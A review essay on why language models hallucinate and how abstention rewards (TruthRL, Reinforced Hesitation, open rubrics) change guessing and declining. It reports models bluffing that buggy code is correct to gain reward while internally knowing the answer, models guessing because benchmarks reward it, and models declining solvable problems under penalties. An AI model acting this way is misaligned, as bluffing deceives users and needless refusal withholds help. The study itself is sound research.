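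The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that some errors arise in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its explanation of why many errors survive later training is an argument about incentives, which depends on how developers behave. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, contains the same theorems and adds an experiment.

### Errors from pretraining

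The proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the source of the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

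The error rate is how often the model's statements are false, the misclassification rate is the share of the test the model gets wrong, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's text above it.

A model can fail the test by giving a false statement too much probability. Each such statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test but more than 1/E of the model's output, which gives the factor of 2. A model can also give true statements too little probability. If these make up 10% of real text, they make up 5% of the test, and a well-calibrated model also puts about 10% of its output below the threshold. True statements below the threshold can make up at most V/E of all the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest of that 10% is false.

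Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from s, the share of training examples that give the only answer to a particular question:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, E is 364. If there are a billion training examples and 20% of them are the only mention of someone's birthday, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model would then state a false birthday at least 19% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term subtracts 90 points, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless.

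The bound builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If one in five of the birds a naturalist has recorded was the only one of its species, about one in five of the next birds will probably belong to a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many never appeared. A model that imitates text full of dates will supply dates for the missing facts too. The bound is nearly tight, because a model that memorizes every fact in the training text and picks dates at random for the rest has an error rate close to s.

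A finished chatbot can still avoid false answers. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because its output looks nothing like the training text and δ is therefore large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the more useful example of a program that answers using a database and a calculator and declines everything else. Later training can therefore remove these errors by making the model imitate its training text less closely.

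Models also make errors about facts that appear more than once in the training text. For example, they often invent references to books and articles, even though real ones usually appear there many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. They also attribute letter-counting mistakes to models processing text as tokens rather than single letters.

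### Why guessing scores higher

Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model has learned about the question. The proof assumes a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which the grader will accept. Their chances of being accepted add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero. On average, that answer earns more than "I don't know", which always earns nothing. For an unknown birthday, the most likely of the 365 dates has a chance of at least 0.27%.

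Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors a 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know". The sample is small, and the researchers note that one of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests do accept "I don't know".

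Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show that scoring by accuracy can favor the less reliable model. Researchers tested two OpenAI models on the questions as written, then again after telling them that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
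| o4-mini, question as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

On the original questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Only about 9% of those guesses were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

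### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in each question, which they call an "open rubric". In their main experiment, the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, such as 75% of a point. This creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, since in both cases answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

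They then asked whether this scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers each question twice. If the two answers agree, the model gives the first one, and if not, it says "I don't know". The table shows SimpleQA scores, multiplied by 100, without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Net score, no rubric | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
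|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a rubric, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy by 7 points. A developer who wanted a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. With the rubric stated, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties (0, 1, 3 and 9).

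The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because abstaining has no benefit there and the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The second column also shows that the check scores better under a penalty even when the model isn't told the penalty. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high. Telling the models about a penalty of 1 raised all four net scores even without the check, and telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy by 9 points.

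At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although the scoring stated in the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. In Kalai and colleagues' results, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. Stating the rules helps only to the extent that a model can estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate.

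### Training on problems that always have an answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how training with right-or-wrong rewards affects a model. They took about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to make some of them unanswerable by removing a condition, making one vague or introducing a contradiction.

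In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The altered version omits the starting number. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered that 37 was erased. That fits the average if the numbers ran from 27 to 44, but many other solutions also fit.

The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. In ordinary training every problem was solvable, so "I don't know" never earned a reward, even though each prompt included an instruction to write it if the model didn't know the answer. Abstention on unanswerable problems, which was not frequent even before training, fell in all four models tested. On a set of word problems called UMWP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time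 before training and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable word problems (UMWP) | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Abstains on altered competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
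| Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Solves grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Solves competition problems (AMC 2023) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The larger models quickly learned to abstain. The smallest model needed more examples and reached about 90% when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect on any model, while making 50% unanswerable lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%.

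Training on mathematics also made the models abstain on factual questions, and Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. That conclusion goes too far, because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

The reward may also have taught the models to give up on hard problems. If a model can't tell whether a problem is solvable, and 10% are not, "I don't know" earns 0.1 points on average. Answering earns 0.9 times the chance of solving a solvable problem, which is less than 0.1 when that chance is below 11%. This could explain part of the drop on AMC problems, though that test has only 40 questions. The training data were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged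 87% successful.

Standard training also leaves many wrong answers on problems that are merely difficult. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes models trained with an adjustable abstention setting, where zero corresponds to ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, changing the setting cut a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from about 79% to 9%, while its success rate fell by only about 3 points. The paper gives examples of the model abstaining when it ran short of time, could not recall a technique or found a mistake in its reasoning.

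### Reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* tests abstention more broadly, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it at a stated dose per kilogram. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

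The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, with the ordinary chatbots they were built from. The reasoning models abstained less on every dataset, by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science questions. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. Allowing one of them, s1.1, to reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

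This comparison does not isolate the effect of a reward, because both reasoning models learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models. The tests on Tülu 3 are more informative, since its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, then worsened after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The researchers suspect that a clear-cut reward for correctness makes a model worse at handling uncertain questions. They did not retrain Tülu with a different reward, so the problems used in that stage could also have caused the drop.

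A system prompt that listed situations in which to abstain improved both kinds of model without causing many needless abstentions. The models could therefore recognize more unanswerable questions than they did by default. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports similar evidence that models detect unsolvable problems without saying so.

### Changing how much a bluff pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the incentive directly. In one task, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns r points if the input works. If it answers "correct", it earns b points without any check, even if the function is buggy.

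Reporting the bug earns a higher average reward when p × r > b, where p is the chance that the model's example works. This is the same break-even rule, except that the dishonest response now has the guaranteed reward. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, p was 73.5% before reinforcement learning. If a working example earns 1 point, bluffing earns more on average once b exceeds 0.735.

Training followed this rule closely in seven setups, which also included logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics. When honesty earned more reward at the start, no run ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Most runs clearly below the threshold ended that way. Just below it, some models stayed honest because they got better at the task before bluffing became widespread.

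On the simpler logic puzzles, the researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training. In models that learned to bluff, the classifier could still identify the true answer after training. The reward had changed what the model reported without removing the information needed for an honest answer.

Rewarding honest reports too heavily caused a different problem. When a bug report earned three times as much reward as a bluff on average, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

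### Do benchmark scores really steer training?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers indirectly optimize for public benchmarks, even though they can train models with any reward they like, because benchmark scores guide their choice of data, designs and training methods. They note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the benchmarks the preprint examines. In its summary of the preprint, OpenAI concludes that adding a few tests that reward caution is not enough while the main scoreboards "keep rewarding lucky guesses".

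This is plausible, but the researchers do not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from leaderboards. Their results also show that developers can resist leaderboard pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions and scored below an older model on accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third. The evidence from training is stronger because the right-or-wrong score is itself the reward during training.

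A more basic objection is that models make things up because they lack knowledge, whatever the reward. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that incentives shape behavior but "do not provide grounding", and that false statements follow from how language models generate text. No reward for abstaining can tell a model an unknown birthday, but the model can avoid stating a false one if it has some indication that it doesn't know. GPT-5-mini's well-chosen abstentions suggest that such indications exist. They are incomplete, since Gemini 3 Pro still answered about 9% of the questions wrongly after the consistency check, mostly because it had made compatible mistakes twice.

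Kalai and colleagues accept that both missing knowledge and bad incentives contribute. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis does not separate the two causes experimentally and proposes doing so by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer.

### Would search solve the problem?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the proof about grading applies to any system, including one with a search engine. A chatbot that can look up a birthday has less need to guess, but when a search finds nothing conclusive, a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Search also does little to reduce errors in counting or calculation.

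*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also argues that right-or-wrong rewards fail to teach search agents when to abstain, but warns that models rewarded for declining may stop searching, since searching takes many steps and declining takes one. The researchers therefore based each question's reward for abstaining on how often an earlier version of the model had answered it correctly, and adjusted the reward when the model declined too often.

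### Should one reward teach both solving and abstaining?

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which studies models that must finish within a fixed number of tokens, also defends right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose every attempt at a hard problem either gives a wrong answer or runs out of tokens. If errors are penalized, running out of tokens scores higher than a wrong answer, so training pushes the model towards not answering. With a right-or-wrong reward, every attempt scores zero, so the model's behavior on that problem doesn't change and it can still find a solution later. Wei and colleagues presented the penalty's push towards not answering as an advantage, because it teaches the model to abstain.

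In the experiments, penalties led to longer responses, more unfinished ones and fewer correct answers. The researchers recommend first training the model to solve problems, then using a separately tuned confidence threshold to decide which answers to submit. This approach depends on a good measure of confidence after training.

### Are three outcomes enough?

Scoring every response as correct, wrong or abstaining treats all errors alike, even though a mistaken acronym is usually harmless and a mistaken weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. The three categories also don't capture responses that are partly right, omit a doubtful detail, ask a question or say "probably". Kalai and colleagues call their scheme "a false trichotomy", but argue that it is better than a right-or-wrong division with no place for "I don't know".

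Asking a model for a numerical confidence gives more information, but it does not replace abstention. Humanity's Last Exam already measures calibration alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly and labels each answer "0% sure" would be perfectly calibrated, yet would mislead a user who ignored the percentages every time.

Open rubrics also have a practical limit, because people seldom tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model that abstains well when the prompt states a penalty of 3 must still infer that a similar penalty applies in an ordinary conversation about medicine or elevators.

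## Three-valued rewards in language models: TruthRL

A right-or-wrong reward can teach a model to guess, and the simplest remedy is to give "I don't know" its own score. Godin and colleagues did this for their graph-walking agent in 2019. TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues developed at Meta and two American universities, applies the idea to language models. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the break-even confidence is 50%.

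### How an abstention gets its advantage

TruthRL uses GRPO, so the effect of an abstention's reward depends on the other responses in its group. The table shows two groups of four responses under TruthRL's three-valued reward and under a binary reward. Wei and colleagues used the binary reward for comparison, and it gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

| Group | Response | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, three-valued reward |
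|---|---|---|---|
| One abstention, three errors | Abstention | 0 | +1.73 |
| | Each error | 0 | −0.58 |
| One correct answer, one abstention, two errors | Correct answer | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| | Abstention | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| | Each error | −0.58 | −0.90 |

In the first group, the three-valued rewards have a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, which puts the abstention 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. The binary reward gives all four responses −1, so the model learns nothing from them. In the second group, the binary reward pushes the model away from the abstention as strongly as from the errors. The three-valued reward pushes it slightly toward the abstention and five times as strongly toward the correct answer.

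Under the three-valued reward, an abstention has a positive advantage when errors outnumber correct answers in its group, and a negative one when correct answers outnumber errors. Replacing one error in the second group with a correct answer would change the abstention's advantage from +0.30 to −0.30. The group provides a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right, so nobody has to label in advance which questions the model should decline. However, in groups with only errors and abstentions, abstentions always have a positive advantage. *KARL* (2026) finds that these groups dominate what a model learns about abstention, and links them to models that decline too much.

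Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried to make the reward respond more to a question's difficulty. They added 1 − 2p to the abstention's advantage, where p is the share of the group's answers that are correct. This raises the abstention's advantage from +1.73 to +2.73 in the first group and from +0.30 to +0.63 in the second. Like the original advantage, the added term changes sign when half the answers are correct, so it strengthens the push toward or away from abstaining without moving the threshold. The method recognized unanswerable questions better than TruthRL's reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, and each method had only one training run.

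They first tried setting the abstention's reward itself to 1 − 2p, which lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. In GRPO, changing one reward changes every advantage in the group, so in the second group above, this version would lower the correct answer's advantage from +1.51 to +1.35.

### Fewer errors, but also fewer correct answers

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. NaturalQuestions asks for single facts, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several. In one setting the models answered from memory, and in the other they also received retrieved documents. Every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if uncertain, and a larger Llama model judged the answers.

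The table shows results for Llama with retrieval, averaged over the four benchmarks. For R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 responses to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and trained the model to imitate the resulting answers. RLKF is an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching models to refuse questions they can't answer.

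| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Imitating reference answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −17.8 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% | −6.6 |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% | +1.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | +4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | +25.6 |

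TruthRL improved on the untrained model in every column. Compared with the binary reward, it produced 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer errors per 100 questions. This is a net benefit only if an error does more than 7.8 / 28.9, or about 0.27, times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This threshold varies from 0.18 on CRAG to 0.48 on HotpotQA. The binary model may be better for someone who can easily check answers.

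TruthRL had the highest net score in 14 of the 16 comparisons across both models, both settings and all four benchmarks, and R-Tuning had the highest in the other two. TruthRL's net score was below zero in five of the 16, including all four on MuSiQue, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher in those five.

TruthRL also worked on models of other sizes, from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, had an average error rate of 21.0% after training, compared with 28.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still had the higher net score, 36.8 to 29.9, because it answered many more questions correctly. Llama would score higher only if the penalty for an error were at least about twice the reward for a correct answer.

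Training a model on its own current responses appears to matter. When Wei and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on a fixed set of response pairs, its average net score was −10.1. Building new pairs from the updated model after each round raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

### Does it decline the right questions?

A model can lower its error rate by declining questions at random, so Wei and colleagues checked which questions TruthRL declined. They selected the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly. The model trained with a binary reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly. A model that always abstained would have scored perfectly on this subset, but TruthRL declined only 24% of CRAG questions overall, so its abstentions were selective.

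TruthRL also avoided needless abstention on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test unlike the data it was trained on. It solved 84.6% of the problems and declined 2.7%, while the R-Tuning model declined 91.3%.

On questions that compare two named things, such as which of two is larger, TruthRL cut the error rate from 39.8% to 16.5%. Most of this improvement came from more correct answers, which rose by 19 points, while abstentions rose by only 4, from 10.7% to 14.6%. The researchers present the result as evidence that TruthRL resists guessing, but the small rise in abstentions makes it harder to interpret.

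Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found the same pattern more widely. They compared TruthRL with a filter that withholds the original model's least certain answers, and they set the filter so that both systems answered the same number of questions. Under that condition, one system can make fewer errors only by giving better answers or by better choosing which ones to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter that withholds 20 answers, 17 of them wrong, leaves 23 errors among 80 answers, or 29%. If training also corrects four more errors than it introduces, 19 remain, or 24%.

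The best filter measured how much several sampled answers differed in meaning. Across three models and three benchmarks, an average of 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which questions to decline, and its advantage came from correcting errors.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with a plain right-or-wrong reward and used a separate classifier, which read the model's internal activity, to decide which answers to withhold. At matched answer rates, this system gave a smaller share of wrong answers than TruthRL, by 1.5 points on average, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is small, but the classifier's threshold can be changed at any time, whereas TruthRL's tendency to decline is fixed once training ends. TruthRL, however, needs no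 second component when in use.

### Adding knowledge and reasoning rewards

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a full point for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 earlier attempts. Any other response to such a question lost a point, even a correct one. This raised the binary reward's average net score from 4.5 to 11.7 but lowered TruthRL's from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers suggest that the labels marking these questions became outdated as the model learned.

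They next had a language model judge whether the written reasoning was useful (1) or not (0), and combined this score with the outcome reward in three ways.

| Reward on CRAG | Net score | Error rate | Useful reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.2 | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| Outcome × (1 + reasoning) | 37.0 | 19.4% | 54.7% |
| Outcome + 0.5 × reasoning | 36.1 | 19.1% | 59.1% |
| Outcome × reasoning, for correct answers only | 35.6 | 19.3% | 55.1% |

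Only the sum improved the reasoning. Under the formula in the second row, a wrong answer oddly loses 2 points if its reasoning is useful but only 1 if its reasoning is useless. In the last row, a correct answer with poor reasoning earns 0, the same as an abstention.

The method of checking answers during training mattered far more than these additions. When a simple rule replaced the language-model judge, the error rate fell to 3.6% and the net score was −3.6, which means the model gave no correct answers and abstained on 96.4% of questions. A rule may reject a correct answer because of its wording. For example, one CRAG reference says that the singer Lizzo "has never won" an award, and the judge accepted the answer "0" though the wording differs. If the checker rejects enough correct answers, abstaining becomes the best policy even for a model that knows them.

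### Changing the values

Wei and colleagues chose 0 as the reward for abstaining after also trying −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to break-even confidences of 25% and 75%.

| Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

TruthRL concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But the net score also counts an abstention as 0, so it favors the model trained with that value. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model in the last row does best, with 51.6 points per 100 questions to 49.2.

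Abstention changed by 18 percentage points in this test. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different abstention rewards and found that its answer rate barely changed. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the abstention reward's value except in groups that contain all three outcomes.

Reinforced Hesitation, which Mohamadi and colleagues tested on competition mathematics, varies the error penalty λ instead. It uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the division, so a larger penalty has a larger effect in any group that mixes errors with other responses. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B and scored each one under every penalty. The table gives points per 100 problems, with the best result for each penalty in bold.

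| Trained with | Scored at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **89.0** | 78.1 | 67.1 | 34.4 | −20.2 |
| λ = 1 | 88.3 | **81.8** | **75.3** | 55.8 | 23.3 |
| λ = 2 | 86.8 | 80.9 | 74.9 | **57.1** | 27.3 |
| λ = 5 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| λ = 10 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 51.6 | **39.2** |

The model trained with λ = 1 came within 1.3 points of the best score at every penalty up to 5. Training for the exact penalty mattered much more at λ = 10.

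The penalty had sharper effects on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and wrong answers fell below 2%. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles at training step 80, but only about 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it ended up declining every puzzle, which earns 0. The model trained with λ = 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the λ = 20 penalty, so training missed a policy that answered some puzzles and earned more. Che and colleagues analyze why this happens.

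Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models on medical entrance-exam questions, which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

| λ | Break-even confidence | Answer rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% |

The answer rate fell much faster than in mathematics, where the model trained with λ = 5 still answered 87% of the problems. The medical model was right only half the time to begin with, so far fewer of its answers met a strict threshold. At λ = 10 it declined almost every question. A penalty that produces a useful assistant in one subject can therefore produce one that rarely answers in another.

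The researchers tested whether the abstentions were well chosen by giving the declined questions to the model trained without a penalty. That model solved 88.5% of all the mathematics problems but only 33.6% of those that the λ = 1 model declined. The λ = 10 model declined many more problems, and the unpenalized model solved 75.2% of them. Answering all the declined problems would still have lost points on average, because the penalty for an error was ten times the reward for a correct answer.

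The models' stated reasons for declining were less informative. In 59% of 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles, the model mentioned time or effort, for example that the puzzle was taking too long. These explanations were similar whether or not a less cautious model could usually solve the puzzle. In one case, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized model but gave up one step before the solution.

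### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each level of risk takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on randomly chosen penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It did slightly worse than a model trained with λ fixed at 3.6, the average of the penalties. If a model's responses don't depend on the stated penalty, its expected reward is the same as with the average penalty, so training can make considerable progress without the model learning to use the stated penalty.

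Prompts alone had even less effect on 11 existing models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts stated penalties of up to 100 points for an error. No model ever abstained on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. However, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% with a 100-point penalty. In one mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 noted the penalty, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, and then gave a wrong answer.

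### Asking cautious models first

A program can also use an abstention as a signal to try another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the λ = 10 model first. If it declined, they tried the λ = 5 model, and so on down to λ = 0, stopping at the first answer. The table compares this cascade with single models and with majority voting, which takes the most common of several responses from the unpenalized model.

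| Method, on competition mathematics | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 alone | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 1 |
| λ = 1 alone | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1 |
| Cascade from λ = 10 to λ = 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| Cascade from λ = 10 to λ = 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |
| Majority of 16 responses | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 16 |

The full cascade came within about a point of majority voting while using a tenth of the queries. Its last step added 1.4 points of correct answers and 3.1 points of wrong ones, so it is worth including only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.46 times the reward for a correct one. The shorter cascade made about 40% fewer errors than the λ = 0 model while solving as many problems, but the λ = 1 model alone did nearly as well with one query. The cascade also requires keeping several trained models available.

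Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the same model again when it declines. This can work because its responses vary. On the logic puzzles, allowing the λ = 1 model up to 64 attempts raised its correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remainder, mostly wrong answers, grew from about 3% to 7%, as repeated asking gradually undid the caution the model had learned from the penalty.

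### The same reward with different starting models

Jha and colleagues show that the effect of an abstention reward depends heavily on a model's training before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of questions their models declined to answer. Qwen3-4B went straight to reinforcement learning. Granite-3.3-2B first learned to imitate examples that gave "I don't know" as the answer to either a random 30% of the questions or the questions the original model had got wrong.

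| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Qwen, medical | Granite, medical, random 30% | Granite, medical, its own errors | Granite, mathematics, its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 44% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 6.5% | 21% | 8% | 81% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 73% | 7% | 96% |

With TruthRL's abstention reward of 0, Granite declined to answer between 7% and 96% of the questions. Qwen responded more gradually to changes in the reward. Raising its abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.3 cut wrong answers from 39.3% to 10.3% and correct ones from 60.6% to 48.0%.

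Labeling a model's own errors worked worse than choosing questions at random. About 60% of the examples said "I don't know", which the researchers suggest was too many for reinforcement learning to undo their effect. This explanation fits the mathematics results but not the medical ones, where the same preparation left abstention below 10%. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences between settings mean little.

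### When the dataset labels the unanswerable questions

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, gave credit for abstaining only when the dataset marked a question as unanswerable. They used TimeQA, whose questions ask what was true at a particular time. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The correct response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom she married later. The reward, leaving out half a point for correct formatting, was

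- 1 for "No Answer" to an unanswerable question
- up to 2 for an answer to an answerable question: 1 for an exact match, plus a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in wording
- 0 for answering an unanswerable question or declining an answerable one

A wrong answer to an answerable question never scores below "No Answer", so, as with Abstain-R1, the reward gives the model no incentive to abstain when it can't answer such a question correctly.

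The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to imitate step-by-step reasoning from a larger model, then applied GRPO. The trained model gave exactly the expected response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o. But on the easier set, it declined only 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions, and it also declined 228 answerable ones.

Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable. When Zhou and colleagues raised this to 50%, the model declined every test question. The reward explains much of this. Answers to answerable questions earned the model trained on the original mixture roughly 1 point each. With that mixture, a model with the same skill would average about 0.9 points by always answering and 0.12 by always declining. With the even mixture, either policy would average about half a point. Early in training, before the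 model can answer well, always declining earns a higher reward than always answering and is also much easier to learn.

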